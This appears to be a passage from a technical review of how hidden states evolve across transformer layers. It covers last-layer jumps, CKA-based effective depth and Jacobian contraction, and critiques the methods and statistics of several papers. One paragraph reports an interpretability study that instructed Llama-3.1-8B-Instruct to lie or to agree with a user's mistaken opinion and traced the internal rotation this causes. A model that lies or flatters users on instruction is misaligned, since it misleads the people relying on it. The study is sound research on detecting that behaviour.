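LayerSkip is a partial test of the idea that the last layer translates the state into output directions. Its developers trained every layer to make usable predictions through an output classifier, so the last layer should have less to translate. As expected, LayerSkip has the smallest minimum turn in the table, but the table has no ordinary 8B Llama model for comparison. LayerSkip still turns the state by at least 31 degrees, which Shibata and colleagues take as a sign that the jump persists even when the middle layers can predict words.

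Some models, including Llama-3.2-1B, the Gemma models and OPT, use the same vectors as input embeddings and output vectors. This sharing is not enough to cause a large last turn, since OPT doesn't have one. It might contribute, because the state starts at the current token's vector and has to end near the next token's. Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2B do have the highest last-layer rates in the table, but they are also the shallowest models.

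### Training models without the jump

Shibata and colleagues suspect that the jump is a flaw. In their view, the middle layers contribute too little and the last layer has to make up for it. To test this, they added a penalty on displacement to the usual training loss:

loss = prediction loss + λ Σ w_l Ψ_l

The weights w_l add up to 1 and increase with depth at a rate set by a parameter α. If α is 0, every layer has the same weight. If α is 1, the last three layers have weights of 0.09, 0.23 and 0.63, in that order. The main experiments used λ = 1. Penalizing only the last layer moved the jump to the second-to-last layer, so the penalty has to cover several layers.

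The table compares ordinary training with α = 1 for models with the Llama architecture at three sizes, trained on 100 billion tokens. The scores are averages over nine tests.

| Model | Layers | Last-layer jump rate, ordinary | With penalty | Average score, ordinary | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 170M | 12 | 7.24 | 0 | 47.5 | 48.5 |
| 1B | 16 | 5.42 | 0 | 55.8 | 56.2 |
| 3.4B | 30 | 5.21 | 0 | 60.2 | 60.8 |

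The penalty removed the jump. In the 3.4B model, the turn at the last layer fell from 32 degrees to about 5. Average test scores did not fall at any model size, so these models evidently do not need the jump to do well.

The jump also cannot improve text prediction by much. With the displacements of the ordinary 3.4B model, the whole penalty would have been only about 0.055, in the same units as the prediction loss. If removing the jump had raised the prediction loss by more than this, training would have kept the jump, assuming that training finds the better of the two solutions.

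The evidence that removing the jump improves a model is weaker. Shibata and colleagues repeated the 170M comparison with ten random seeds, and the average gain was 0.41 points, less than half of the 1.0 points in the table. The penalty lowered the average score with three of the ten seeds. The gain was statistically significant (p = 0.034), but most of it came from a single test:

| Test | Average gain over ten seeds |
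|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 2.1 |
| ARC-easy (school science) | 1.1 |
| SciQ (science questions) | 0.9 |
| The other six tests, on average | −0.1 |

BoolQ is a poor guide for models this small. A program that always answered "yes" would score about 62%, and the models averaged 57% without the penalty and 59% with it. The gains on the two science tests are more convincing because they appeared with nine of the ten seeds. Accuracy on LAMBADA, the test closest to ordinary next-word prediction, was 32.2% without the penalty and 32.0% with it.

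The 1B and 3.4B comparisons each rest on one pair of training runs. Their gains of 0.4 and 0.6 points are smaller than the variation between seeds at 170M, where the ordinary models ranged from 47.3 to 48.5. After both 3.4B models were trained further to follow instructions, GPT-4 rated the penalized one higher by an average of 0.46 over five seeds. But the seeds varied only this later training, so all five comparisons started from the same two models.

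Even a reliable gain would not show that the jump is harmful, because the penalty also affects other layers. In the 1B model, it reduced the turn at each of the last five layers and slightly increased it at most of the earlier ones. The largest increase was at the first layer, from 60 to 64 degrees. The largest among the middle layers was at layer 10, from 27 to 29 degrees. Shibata and colleagues interpret such increases as better use of the middle layers.

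One of the paper's results is evidence against this interpretation. With α = 0, every layer of the 170M model turned the state less than in ordinary training, and the turns at layers 2 to 11 fell from 27–36 degrees to 14–19 degrees. By the paper's reasoning, this should have made the middle layers more redundant, but the average score was 48.3, almost the same as the best result of 48.5. These scores, which come from a single seed, suggest that a general penalty on turning may help a small model a little, whether or not it shifts work to the middle layers.

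Shibata and colleagues also found that the penalized models predicted text better than unpenalized ones when the computation stopped at a middle layer. This follows partly from the penalty itself. If the last few layers hardly turn the state, the states before them already point in nearly the final direction, and the output step can use them almost as well as the final state.

The choice of baseline also matters, because Shibata and colleagues divided the training text into 200,000 small steps to make the jump larger. A 170M model trained on the same number of tokens in 20,000 larger steps had a jump rate of only 1.93, compared with 7.24 for the baseline. Changing the number of steps therefore varies the jump without any penalty, but Shibata and colleagues do not report test scores for the model trained in fewer steps.

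## Similarity between layers and between updates

Gahtan and colleagues compare every layer of a model with every other layer, whereas turning angles and jump rates compare only adjacent layers. They condense the results into a single number, effective depth. In 15 of their 16 models, hidden states at different layers are more similar than they would be if each layer added something unrelated to what the others add. The size of this excess depends on the model family and also on how the researchers average over tokens.

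### Centered kernel alignment

The comparison uses centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed as a way to compare neural networks. CKA does not compare the vectors of two layers directly. It compares how each layer arranges a set of texts:

1. Run n passages through the model and record one vector per passage at layer A.
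2. Subtract the average vector, then take the dot product of every pair of passages. The result is an n × n table that shows which passages are close together at layer A.
3. Make the same table for layer B.
4. Treat each table as one long list of numbers and compute the cosine similarity between the two lists.

If H and H′ are the centered matrices for the two layers, with one row per passage, an equivalent formula is

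CKA(H, H′) = ‖H′ᵀH‖² / ( ‖HᵀH‖ ‖H′ᵀH′‖ )

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm. CKA ranges from 0 to 1. It equals 1 if the vectors at one layer are a rotated, mirrored or uniformly rescaled version of the vectors at the other.

Kornblith and colleagues wanted to compare separately trained networks. Such networks can hold the same information in different coordinates, so a useful measure has to ignore rotations. Layers of a single transformer, however, all write to the same residual stream. If every vector rotates by 90 degrees between two layers, the hidden states have changed, but their CKA is still 1.

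CKA also tends to be too high when the vectors have many coordinates relative to the number of passages, a problem that *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) discusses. Gahtan and colleagues used 10,000 passages of up to 512 tokens. With that many passages, unrelated random vectors had a CKA of 0.09 at width 1,024, and the expected value at width 4,096 is about 0.29. The bias is smaller for real hidden states because they vary mainly along a few directions. When the researchers used a corrected version of CKA on seven models, their results hardly changed.

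### From pairs of layers to effective depth

Let ρ(k) be the average CKA of all pairs of layers that are k layers apart. Effective depth is

D = L / ( 1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/L) ρ(k) ), summed over k = 1, …, L − 1

In statistics, the same formula estimates how many independent observations a series of correlated ones is equivalent to. Gahtan and colleagues use only its weighting, because hidden states do not meet the conditions for that interpretation.

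There are L − k pairs of layers at distance k, so the formula gives each pair a weight of (1 − k/L) / (L − k), which always equals 1/L. All pairs count equally, so effective depth is one divided by the average CKA over the full L × L table of layers, including each layer's similarity of 1 with itself. Effective depth is 1 if all layers arrange the passages identically and L if they are all unrelated.

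To interpret a measured value, one needs to know what a residual stream would give if its updates had nothing in common. Suppose that the updates are uncorrelated, equally large and equally spread over the possible directions, and ignore the embedding. The state at layer i is then a sum of i updates, and the state at a later layer j contains the same i updates plus j − i new ones. The overlap between the two states is proportional to i, and their own sizes are proportional to i and j, so

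CKA(h_i, h_j) = i² / (i × j) = i/j

For a model with three layers, the table is:

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Layer 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Layer 3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |

The nine entries add up to 6, so the average is 2/3 and the effective depth is 1.5. In a model with L layers, the entries above the diagonal in column j add up to (1 + 2 + … + (j − 1)) / j, or (j − 1)/2. Over all columns this gives L(L − 1)/4. Doubling it to include the entries below the diagonal and adding L for the diagonal itself gives L(L + 1)/2. The average entry is then (L + 1)/(2L), and the reference value for effective depth is

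D = 2L / (L + 1)

If updates were uncorrelated, the effective depth would be below 2 for any number of layers. For Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, it would be 64/33, or 1.94. The measured effective depth is about 1.48, which is 24% lower. The average CKA similarity between layers is 0.68, compared with 0.52 for uncorrelated updates.

The gap can be at most (L − 1)/(2L), or 48% for a 32-layer model, because effective depth cannot fall below 1. Llama's gap is half this maximum. A gap of 44% in a model of the same depth means that all layers arrange the passages in almost the same way.

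### Low effective depth and unused layers

Llama, with 32 layers, has an effective depth of 1.48. Even if every layer added something entirely new, effective depth would be only 1.94, because each state contains all the updates before it. The low value therefore does not mean that 30 layers contribute nothing. Dividing effective depth by the number of layers makes this misreading more likely, because even uncorrelated updates would give a ratio of only 0.061 at 32 layers and about half that at 64. Llama's ratio is 0.046, and untrained networks have similarly low ratios.

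Deleting layers is a more direct test. Gahtan and colleagues removed layers without retraining, starting with those that change the state's direction least, and measured the effect on perplexity. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options a model has for the next token. OLMo-2-1B has an effective depth of 1.12, yet removing one of its 16 layers raised its perplexity by more than 10%. Removing one layer from Llama-3.1-8B kept the increase within 10%, but removing two did not.

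How much a layer's removal changes effective depth is not a reliable guide to whether a model can do without that layer. Removing two layers chosen this way raised Llama's perplexity from 4.6 to 662, while removing two chosen by turning angle raised it only to 5.8.

In the Qwen3.5 family, models with a lower ratio of effective depth to layers score higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (r = −0.90 over five models). This correlation doesn't make the ratio more meaningful, because the larger models in the family are also deeper, and the ratio falls with depth even if the updates are uncorrelated.

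### Gaps by family

The 16 models cluster by family. The table shows how far each family falls below the reference, both with ordinary averaging over all tokens and with the three controls for very long token vectors described earlier. A negative gap means that the layers are less similar than they would be if the updates were uncorrelated. The main direction is the one along which the passages vary most.

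| Models | All tokens | Second token only | Tokens normalized | Main direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, five sizes | 23 to 28% | −7 to 22% | 30 to 42% | 20 to 37% |
| OLMo 2, three sizes | 40 to 41% | 31 to 35% | 40 to 41% | 35 to 36% |
| Qwen3.5, five sizes | 32 to 44% | 16 to 37% | 43 to 45% | 38 to 43% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24% | 41% | 41% | 39% |
| Mistral-7B | 21% | 33% | 42% | 35% |
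| Gemma-3-12B | −17% | 35 or 42% | 34% | 31% |

All 16 models fall below the reference when the researchers normalize the tokens or remove the main direction. With ordinary averaging, only Gemma-3-12B is above it. With the second token alone, all except Pythia-70M, which has just six layers, fall below it. The paper gives two different values for the second token in Gemma-3-12B, without explanation.

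With ordinary averaging, model family predicts the gap better than size does. Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, OLMo-2-7B and Qwen3.5-9B all have 32 layers and a width of 4,096, yet the gap is 21 to 24% in the Llama and Mistral models and 41% in the OLMo and Qwen models.

Most of this difference comes from token norms. After normalization, the gaps of the same four models are 41, 42, 41 and 44%. In Llama and Mistral, the first token's extremely large norm can make it dominate the average of a passage. Within Pythia, normalization also reveals an effect of size, with the gap rising steadily from 30% in the smallest model to 42% in the largest. The models do cluster by family, but the clusters seem to reflect how each family handles a few extreme tokens more than how its layers process ordinary ones.

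The choice of text also matters, although drawing new random samples from the same 10,000 passages barely changes effective depth. Gahtan and colleagues tested different similarity measures on WikiText-103 instead of FineWeb-Edu, and their CKA values imply gaps of about 42% for Llama, 41% for Mistral, 39% for OLMo-2-7B and 37% for Qwen3.5-9B. On this text, the division between the four models disappears. The values for Llama and Mistral are close to those that token normalization gives on FineWeb-Edu, so the long tokens may carry less weight in the WikiText averages.

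Gemma's unusual result appears at more than one size. With ordinary averaging, the gap is 2% for Gemma-3-4B and −8% for Gemma-3-27B. Normalizing the tokens raises these values to 31% and 7%, so the layers of Gemma-3-27B are then only slightly more similar than the reference predicts.

To look for a cause, the researchers switched off parts of the trained Gemma models. Without output normalization, the gap rose to about 48% at all three sizes, close to the maximum. Gemma 3 also normalizes the vectors that attention compares to decide which tokens to read. Without this step, the gap fell to between −47% and −66%. Neither kind of normalization therefore produces the negative gap by itself. The test is rough because the researchers did not retrain the altered models. Their small, briefly trained Gemma models had gaps of about 41% with or without these features, so the negative gap may require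 a larger model or longer training.

### Correlated updates that point in different directions

Gahtan and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to correlated updates. To rule out other causes, they recalculated the reference values using each model's real update sizes and embedding, and all 16 models still fell below them. When they also included the measured similarity between updates, every model came out above its reference, so correlation is more than enough to explain the gap. For Llama, including the correlation lowers the reference from about 2.5 to 1.06, and the measured value is 1.48.

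The updates of neighboring layers are strongly correlated. Their average CKA ranges from 0.60 in Qwen3.5-27B to 0.85 in OLMo-2-1B across the six models for which the paper reports it. Bias cannot explain this, because unrelated random updates would have a CKA of only about 0.34 even at the width of Qwen3.5-27B.

Liu and colleagues found what looks like the opposite. In their models, the angle between a single token's successive updates was typically large, and they describe the correlation as generally weak. They lack a calibrated reference for these angles in language models, but the angle between random directions provides a partial one. In Pythia-410M, which has a width of 1,024, two random directions are nearly always between 86 and 94 degrees apart, so an average of 85 degrees over two million tokens would be a real but weak correlation.

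Both findings can be correct, because CKA ignores rotation and the angle measures it. The following example has four texts and two layers:

| Text | Update at layer 1 | Update at layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| B | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) |
| C | (0, 2) | (−2, 0) |
| D | (0, −2) | (2, 0) |

Every text receives two orthogonal updates, so the angle between successive updates is always 90 degrees. But the updates at layer 2 are those at layer 1, all rotated by the same amount, so the dot products between texts don't change. At both layers, the dot product is −1 for A and B, −4 for C and D, and 0 for A and C. The two tables of dot products are identical, and the CKA is exactly 1.

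The same happens to the accumulated states. If the stream starts at zero, text A's state is (1, 0) after layer 1 and (1, 1) after layer 2, and every text's state turns by 45 degrees. The CKA between the two states is again 1. The effective depth is also 1, as it would be if layer 2 had done nothing.

Averaging over tokens can also make updates look more alike. Suppose each token's update is the sum of a shared part, which is the same for all tokens in the passage and repeats at the next layer, and a random part, which is independent for each token and layer. If the random part has 20 times the squared length of the shared part, the cosine between a token's successive updates is 1/21, an angle of 87 degrees. Averaging over 100 tokens reduces the random part's squared length to 0.2 times that of the shared part, which raises the cosine to 1/1.2, or 0.83, and lowers the angle to 34 degrees.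 Liu and colleagues measured single tokens, whereas Gahtan and colleagues averaged over passages.

Other results suggest that rotation explains at least part of the difference. The calculation for correlated updates predicts more similarity between layers than the models have. This would be expected if the calculation treats similar updates as pointing in the same direction when they are partly rotated.

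The check on WikiText also included effective depth based on cosine similarity, which, unlike CKA, is sensitive to rotation. With uncorrelated updates of equal size, the cosine between the states at layers i and j is √(i/j), which gives a reference value of about 1.46 for 32 layers. The measured values are about 1.31 for Qwen3.5-9B, 1.50 for Mistral, 1.63 for Llama and 1.73 for OLMo-2-7B. By this measure, only Qwen's layers are more similar than in the reference case. The other models' higher values may be partly due to updates getting longer with depth, which makes early and late states less similar. Still, the gap that all four models show with CKA mostly disappears when rotation is taken into account.

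The hidden states of individual tokens also change direction substantially across layers. *OrthoRank* (2025) reports, for Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B, that the cosine between a token's hidden states is high for adjacent layers but falls as the layers get further apart. It is low between the layer just after the first token's norm jumps and the final layer, except for the first token itself, whose direction hardly changes over this range.

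The layers of a transformer can therefore keep similar relations between texts while moving each token in new directions. This is compatible with Liu and colleagues' conclusion that tokens do not follow a smooth curve, because CKA does not measure whether a path is smooth. However, the two groups mostly studied different models, and Pythia is the only family in which both measured updates. Calculating CKA for single tokens and angles for passage averages in the same model would show how much of the difference comes from rotation and how much from averaging.

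### Weakening the residual connection

Layers could resemble one another simply because each one passes on the state it received. To test this, Gahtan and colleagues trained a small 12-layer transformer to predict the text of Shakespeare's plays one character at a time. At each sublayer, they multiplied the stream by a factor γ before adding the sublayer's output:

x becomes γx + f(Norm(x))

Setting γ = 1 gives an ordinary pre-norm model. Each layer has two sublayers, so each layer retains γ² of the state it receives. The table shows averages after 5,000 training steps. The reference value for effective depth is 1.85.

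| γ | Old state retained per layer | Loss on new text | Effective depth | CKA of neighboring layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 3.46 | 1.13 | 0.96 |
| 0.75 | 56% | 1.76 | 1.10 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 3.35 | 1.49 | 0.84 |
| 0.25 | 6% | 3.35 | 3.22 | 0.52 |

Effective depth rose clearly only at γ = 0.5 and 0.25, and those models failed to learn. A model that knows only how common each character is achieves a loss of 3.35. The researchers conclude that the residual connection contributes to low effective depth, and that raising it can conflict with stable training.

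The layers of the failed models became less similar, but these models had not learned to use the preceding text, so they are weak evidence about whether a capable model could have a high effective depth. All the runs also used the same constant learning rate, and the models with weaker residual connections might have learned under different training settings.

With γ = 0.75, each layer retained only 56% of the old state, yet the CKA between neighboring layers was 0.95. In a stream of constant norm, it would have been about 0.32 if the updates had been unrelated to the old state. The updates must therefore have reproduced most of the relations between texts that the weaker residual connection would have lost. In this model, the residual connection alone does not explain why the layers are so similar, which supports attributing the similarity to correlated updates.

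The γ = 1 model reached its best loss of 1.56 after 1,500 steps and then began to memorize the training text. By step 5,000, its predictions on new text were worse than predictions based only on character frequencies. The lower loss at γ = 0.75 therefore does not show that a weaker residual connection improves a model.

The experiment also covers only one small architecture and one text, with three random seeds for each of the two larger values of γ and two for each of the smaller ones. Even its mildest change is large compared with those in full-sized language models. Retaining 56% of a constant-norm stream at each layer is equivalent, by the relation between forgetting and growth described earlier, to norm growth of 78% per layer, while the norm grows by 4.5% per layer in GPT2-XL and 9.5% in Llama 3.1 8B.

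## Contraction in the late layers

In the experiment with weakened residual connections, each layer shrank the state it received by design. Researchers also describe ordinary transformers as contracting in their late layers, but they use the word for four different claims:

- Each layer changes the state by a smaller fraction of its length.
- The states of different tokens move closer together.
- A small change to a state gets smaller as it passes through later layers.
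- Small changes in many directions end up in only a few directions.

Any of these can be true while the others are false. Some also depend on how one treats the growing norm. If two states are 5 apart when each has norm 10, and 20 apart when each has norm 80, the distance between them has quadrupled but has halved relative to the norm.

### The Jacobian and effective rank

The Jacobian of a layer is a matrix that describes how the layer changes a small perturbation. If someone adds a small vector ε to h_(l-1), the state after the layer changes by about J_l ε. The layer adds its update to the state it receives, so

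J_l = I + R_l

The identity matrix I passes the perturbation on unchanged, and R_l describes how the layer's update changes in response to the perturbation. Multiplying the Jacobians of successive layers gives their combined effect.

Every matrix has a set of perpendicular input directions that it stretches or shrinks by factors called singular values, σ_1, σ_2 and so on. Effective rank summarizes how evenly these factors are spread:

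p_i = σ_i² / Σ σ_j²

effective rank = exp( −Σ p_i ln p_i )

If a matrix stretches seven directions equally and flattens all others, its effective rank is 7.

A simple example is a layer that doubles the horizontal coordinate of every state and halves the vertical one. The table follows two pairs of states that start at a distance of 1.

| Layers applied | Distance between states that differ horizontally | Distance between states that differ vertically | Effective rank |
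|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.25 | 1.03 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.125 | 1.00 |

After three layers, the map has shrunk distances along one of its two directions to 1/8 of their original size, yet one pair of states is eight times as far apart. If the norm of the states also doubles at each layer, dividing the states by their norm changes the per-layer factors from 2 and 1/2 to 1 and 1/4, so no distance grows. This division doesn't change the effective rank, because the common factor cancels in p_i.

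| Claim | Quantity that tests it | Growing norm |
|---|---|---|
| Relative steps shrink | ‖u_l‖ / ‖h_(l-1)‖ | divided out |
| Tokens draw together | distance or angle between two tokens' states at the same layer | included in the distance, divided out in the angle |
| Small perturbations shrink | singular values of the Jacobian | included, unless one divides by the norm's growth factor |
| Perturbations lose directions | effective rank of the Jacobian, or of a product of Jacobians | no effect |

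### Relative steps

In Llama 3.1, relative steps fall around the middle of the network, as Csordás and colleagues found, but rise again in the last few layers. The large turns that Shibata and colleagues measured at the end of the network also require updates at least half as long as the state, unless the final normalization caused them. Neither result fits a steady decline in relative step size through to the last layer.

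Norm growth gives indirect evidence from more families, because growth by a factor g requires a relative step of at least g − 1. Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Block Coupling and its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs*, examined more than 30 models, including versions of Llama, Falcon, MPT, Gemma, Qwen, Pythia and GPT-2. For each token, they took the logarithm of the growth factor at every layer and divided its variance by the square of its mean. This ratio is 0 for exactly exponential growth and about 1.5 for a 32-layer model that follows the square-root law. They report near-exponential growth in most of the models.

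This extends the evidence for exponential growth well beyond GPT2-XL, although many of the 30 models are fine-tuned versions of one another. If the growth rate is constant, relative steps can fall from a high value to a lower one, but not towards zero.

In the same study, Aubry and colleagues report that trajectories are fairly straight, but their measurements put them only slightly closer to straight than a random walk. They rescaled every update to length 1, summed them, and divided the number of layers by the length of the sum. A straight path scores 1, and 32 unrelated updates score about 5.7. The trained models averaged 4.25, which in a 32-layer model corresponds to an average angle of 88.6 degrees between updates, compared with 90 for unrelated ones. This agrees with the weak correlation between successive updates that Liu and colleagues found.

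### Distances between tokens

Simplified mathematical models of attention predict that tokens cluster with depth, because attention pulls each token towards a weighted average of the others. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) tested this in GPT-2 by rescaling every token's state to length 1 and measuring the length of their average, which would be 1 if all tokens pointed the same way. Over 20 prompts, this length started at 0.81 and stayed between 0.76 and 0.87 through all twelve layers, which corresponds to typical angles of roughly 40 to 55 degrees between tokens. The token directions therefore did not steadily converge. Since the norm in GPT-2 small grows about fourfold, the raw distances between tokens probably increased.

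Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, studied how instructions change the arrangement of states. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct true and false statements and told it either to answer honestly or to lie. For each instruction and layer, they subtracted the average state for false statements from the average for true ones. The vectors for the two instructions were nearly parallel in the early layers, perpendicular in the middle layers, and almost opposite in the late layers. They also tested models from the OLMo and Qwen families.

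A similar rotation occurred when the model had to agree with a user's mistaken opinion or describe an object's position from another person's viewpoint. When the researchers copied the activity of a few attention heads from lying runs into honest ones, both the answers and the rotation shifted towards those of the lying runs. They interpret this as evidence that the two have a common cause, but do not claim that the rotation produces the lie.

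Such a rotation brings some states closer and moves others apart. Suppose true statements start at +1 and false ones at −1 under both instructions, and the lying instruction later reverses the two positions. The distance between an honest "true" state and a lying "true" state grows from 0 to 2. An honest "true" state and a lying "false" state both lead to the answer "True", and the distance between them falls from 2 to 0, so the late layers group the states by answer along this axis.

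Yang, Chan and colleagues also plotted individual prompts along three chosen directions. Three example trajectories started close together and separated from about layer 9. Part of this separation may come from the growing norm, which spreads the projections even if the angles between the states stay the same. The plot also leaves out most of the distance between states, because it shows only three of 4,096 directions.

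In *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States*, the largest survey of distances, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured the pattern of the distances rather than their size. They tested how closely the distances between a prompt's tokens resemble distances along the branches of a tree. They took four tokens at a time and, for each of the three ways to split them into two pairs, added the distances within the pairs. Their score is half the difference between the largest and second-largest sums, divided by the largest distance in the set, and it is 0 for a perfect tree.

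The survey covers ten models based on Llama or Qwen. The median fell at the end of every model, on every dataset. In Qwen2.5-7B, it was above 0.99 in the middle layers and between 0.55 and 0.68 at the last layer, depending on the dataset. Family mattered more than size. Last-layer medians ranged from 0.43 to 0.63 among models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, but changed by less than 0.04 on average between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

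Yang, Hu and colleagues suggest that the final layers compress the representation, but their statistic cannot show that tokens draw together, because it would stay the same if every distance shrank tenfold. The published values are also impossible under the printed formula, which gives at most 0.29 for points in Euclidean space, the value for the corners of a square. In Qwen2.5-7B, the values are high in roughly the layers where the first token has massive activations. A single distant token sets the largest distance in the set, so the late change may partly reflect the first token returning to an ordinary length.

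None of these studies shows that tokens move closer together in the late layers across several families of trained models. Claims that trajectories converge on an attractor (a state or set of states that nearby states move toward) come from studies of single models.

### Small perturbations

Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, computed the Jacobian of every layer in trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B. They used the last token of each of 1,000 Wikipedia passages and ran each layer on that token alone. The token's attention weight on itself is then always 1, so the Jacobians leave out any effect that a perturbation has by changing where the model attends.

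Fernando and Guitchounts describe each layer partly by its eigenvalues, the factors by which a matrix scales the directions it does not turn. A pair of complex eigenvalues corresponds to a plane in which the matrix rotates and scales vectors. About 98% of the eigenvalues formed such pairs, which they take as a sign that the layers rotate information. But a matrix of this size filled with independent random numbers would have about 99% complex eigenvalues, so the percentage alone is not evidence of learned rotation.

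In Llama, the share of expanding modes (eigenvalues with a magnitude above 1) is lowest in the middle of the network. The paper reports a share of 17 to 30% for layers 6 to 20, followed by a rise in the last twelve layers. An appendix conflicts with these numbers, giving a range of 33 to 61%. Still, the reported profile puts the strongest contraction in the middle layers rather than the late ones.

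The expanding share does not determine whether perturbations grow. The matrix

| | |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0 | 0.9 |

has no eigenvalue above 0.9, yet it turns (0, 1) into (10, 0.9), which is ten times as long. Matrices like this, whose eigenvectors are not perpendicular to one another, are called non-normal. The threshold of 1 also ignores the growing norm. If the norm grows by 9.5% per layer, as it does on average in Llama 3.1 8B, a perturbation that grows by 5% becomes smaller relative to the state.

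A symmetric matrix, by contrast, only stretches or shrinks along perpendicular directions. Fernando and Guitchounts measured how close a layer is to symmetric by comparing the 64 input directions it stretches most with the output directions it maps them to. The overlap is 1 for a symmetric matrix and about 0.016 for unrelated directions in a model of width 4,096.

| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
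|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.005 | 0.06 | 0.66 |

The late layers come closer to symmetry because the identity path dominates them. In Llama, the size of R_l relative to J_l falls from 0.963 to 0.518 over the network. The overlap for R_l alone stays below about 0.20 at every depth there, so the layers' own computation never becomes symmetric.

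The growing norm probably explains part of this fall. In a pre-norm model, a perturbation of fixed length changes the normalized copy less when the state is longer. If the norm doubles and nothing else changes, R_l is halved. A late layer can then seem to respond weakly, even though it responds as strongly as before to a perturbation whose length is a fixed fraction of the state's norm.

Perturbations can grow or shrink even when the identity path dominates. At a ratio of 0.518, a typical random perturbation grows by 17% per layer if the response R_l ε is perpendicular to it on average, and shrinks by 9% if the response cancels a fifth of it on average. Even an unchanged perturbation shrinks relative to the state as the state's norm grows, which is the gradual forgetting described earlier.

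Farid tested growth more directly in trained Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, using 16-token texts. He divided the largest singular value of each layer by the growth of the norm. On average over layers, the most stretched perturbation grew about ten times as much as the norm in Pythia-70M and nine times in Pythia-160M. Without dividing by the norm's growth, the most stretched perturbation became roughly a thousand times longer across the whole network in both models.

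These results rule out the claim that layers in these two models shrink all small perturbations. They do not show what happens to a typical perturbation, because a layer can stretch one direction tenfold and shrink all the others. The norm in this test is also computed over all 16 tokens at once, so the first token, which has a large norm, may dominate it. Researchers would need to measure the average singular value in the late layers, divided by the growth of ordinary tokens' norms, in several model families to establish contraction there.

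### Alignment between layers

A perturbation grows more over many layers if each layer sends it in a direction that the next layer also stretches. Farid compared the logarithm of the whole network's largest stretch with the sum of the logarithms of each layer's largest stretch. The two would be equal if the layers' most stretched directions lined up perfectly. The whole network's logarithm was only 36% of the sum in Pythia-70M and 22% in Pythia-160M.

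Fernando and Guitchounts measured the alignment between adjacent layers by comparing the 64 leading output directions of each layer with the 64 leading input directions of the next. In Llama the average overlap was 0.016, exactly the chance level, and it was 0.019 without the identity path. In OLMo 3 it reached 0.060 without the identity path, and 0.09 to 0.15 in layers 7 to 15. Adjacent layers are therefore slightly aligned in OLMo 3 and hardly aligned at all in Llama.

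Aubry and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They also computed Jacobians without the identity path, but their leading singular directions matched across layers, most strongly between neighboring layers. They call the strength of this match coupling, and it accounted for 80% of the variation in benchmark scores across their models. This correlation does not establish that coupling improves a model.

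However, Aubry and colleagues compared input directions with each other and output directions with each other. Suppose that R_l in every layer turns (1, 0) into (0, 1) and sends (0, 1) to zero. All layers then have the same input direction and the same output direction, so they match perfectly by this measure. But each layer writes in a direction that the next layer sends to zero, so the overlap that Fernando and Guitchounts measure is zero. After n layers, the perturbation (1, 0) has become (1, n), so it grows linearly.

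The studies probably disagree because they compared different things, though they also differ in other ways. Aubry and colleagues used Jacobians from whole prompts, whereas Fernando and Guitchounts ran the layers on single tokens and averaged the Jacobians over texts before extracting directions.

The distinction also affects Aubry and colleagues' explanation of exponential norm growth. If all layers share singular directions, and their input and output directions coincide, a component that each layer increases by a fraction s grows as (1 + s)^l. Coupling alone doesn't guarantee exponential growth, as the example of linear growth shows. In Llama, the input and output directions of R_l overlap little, which is evidence against the second condition.

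### Fewer directions

Fernando and Guitchounts multiplied the Jacobians of all layers to find how many directions a perturbation at the start of the network can take by the end. The last column of the table gives the result when they removed the non-normal part of every Jacobian but kept its eigenvalues.

| Model | Layers | Width | Effective rank over all layers | Without the non-normal part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
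| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 4,096 | 7 | 45 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 32 | 4,096 | 42 or 56 | 314 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 42 | 2,560 | 6 | 39 |

The paper gives two values for OLMo 3, both far below the model's width. The loss of directions is much weaker in an untrained copy.

Effective rank can fall to about seven without the other directions disappearing, so it doesn't establish Fernando and Guitchounts's conclusion that only about seven directions survive in Llama. If a network stretched seven directions a thousandfold and left the remaining 4,089 unchanged, its effective rank would be 7.1 although no perturbation had shrunk. Over 32 layers, that stretch would require growth of only 24% per layer.

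The effective rank falls most steeply when the product includes the early layers, which is another reason not to call this late contraction. For Llama, the exact location of the fall is uncertain because the calculation kept only the 512 largest singular values, so the effective rank could not exceed 512. The published value for the last layer alone is 436. These results would not show a fall from thousands of directions to a few hundred within the late layers.

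Removing the non-normal part raised the effective rank about sixfold in all three models, so the eigenvalues explain only part of the loss of rank. The size of the non-normal part doesn't explain the loss either, because when the researchers replaced that part with random numbers of the same total size, the effective rank rose to 216 in Llama and 349 in OLMo 3. When they instead kept its structure but gave each layer randomly chosen axes, the effective rank rose to only 16 in Llama but to 305 in OLMo 3. The loss in OLMo 3 evidently depends on how its layers line up with one another, which fits the higher overlap between its adjacent layers.

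In *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers*, Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026) counted only the directions in which a small change to the hidden states alters the next-token probabilities. In every model they tested, these directions were few compared with the width, and their number grew gradually with depth. This growth is compatible with the network losing directions as depth increases, because a change made at a late layer passes through fewer remaining layers that could remove it.

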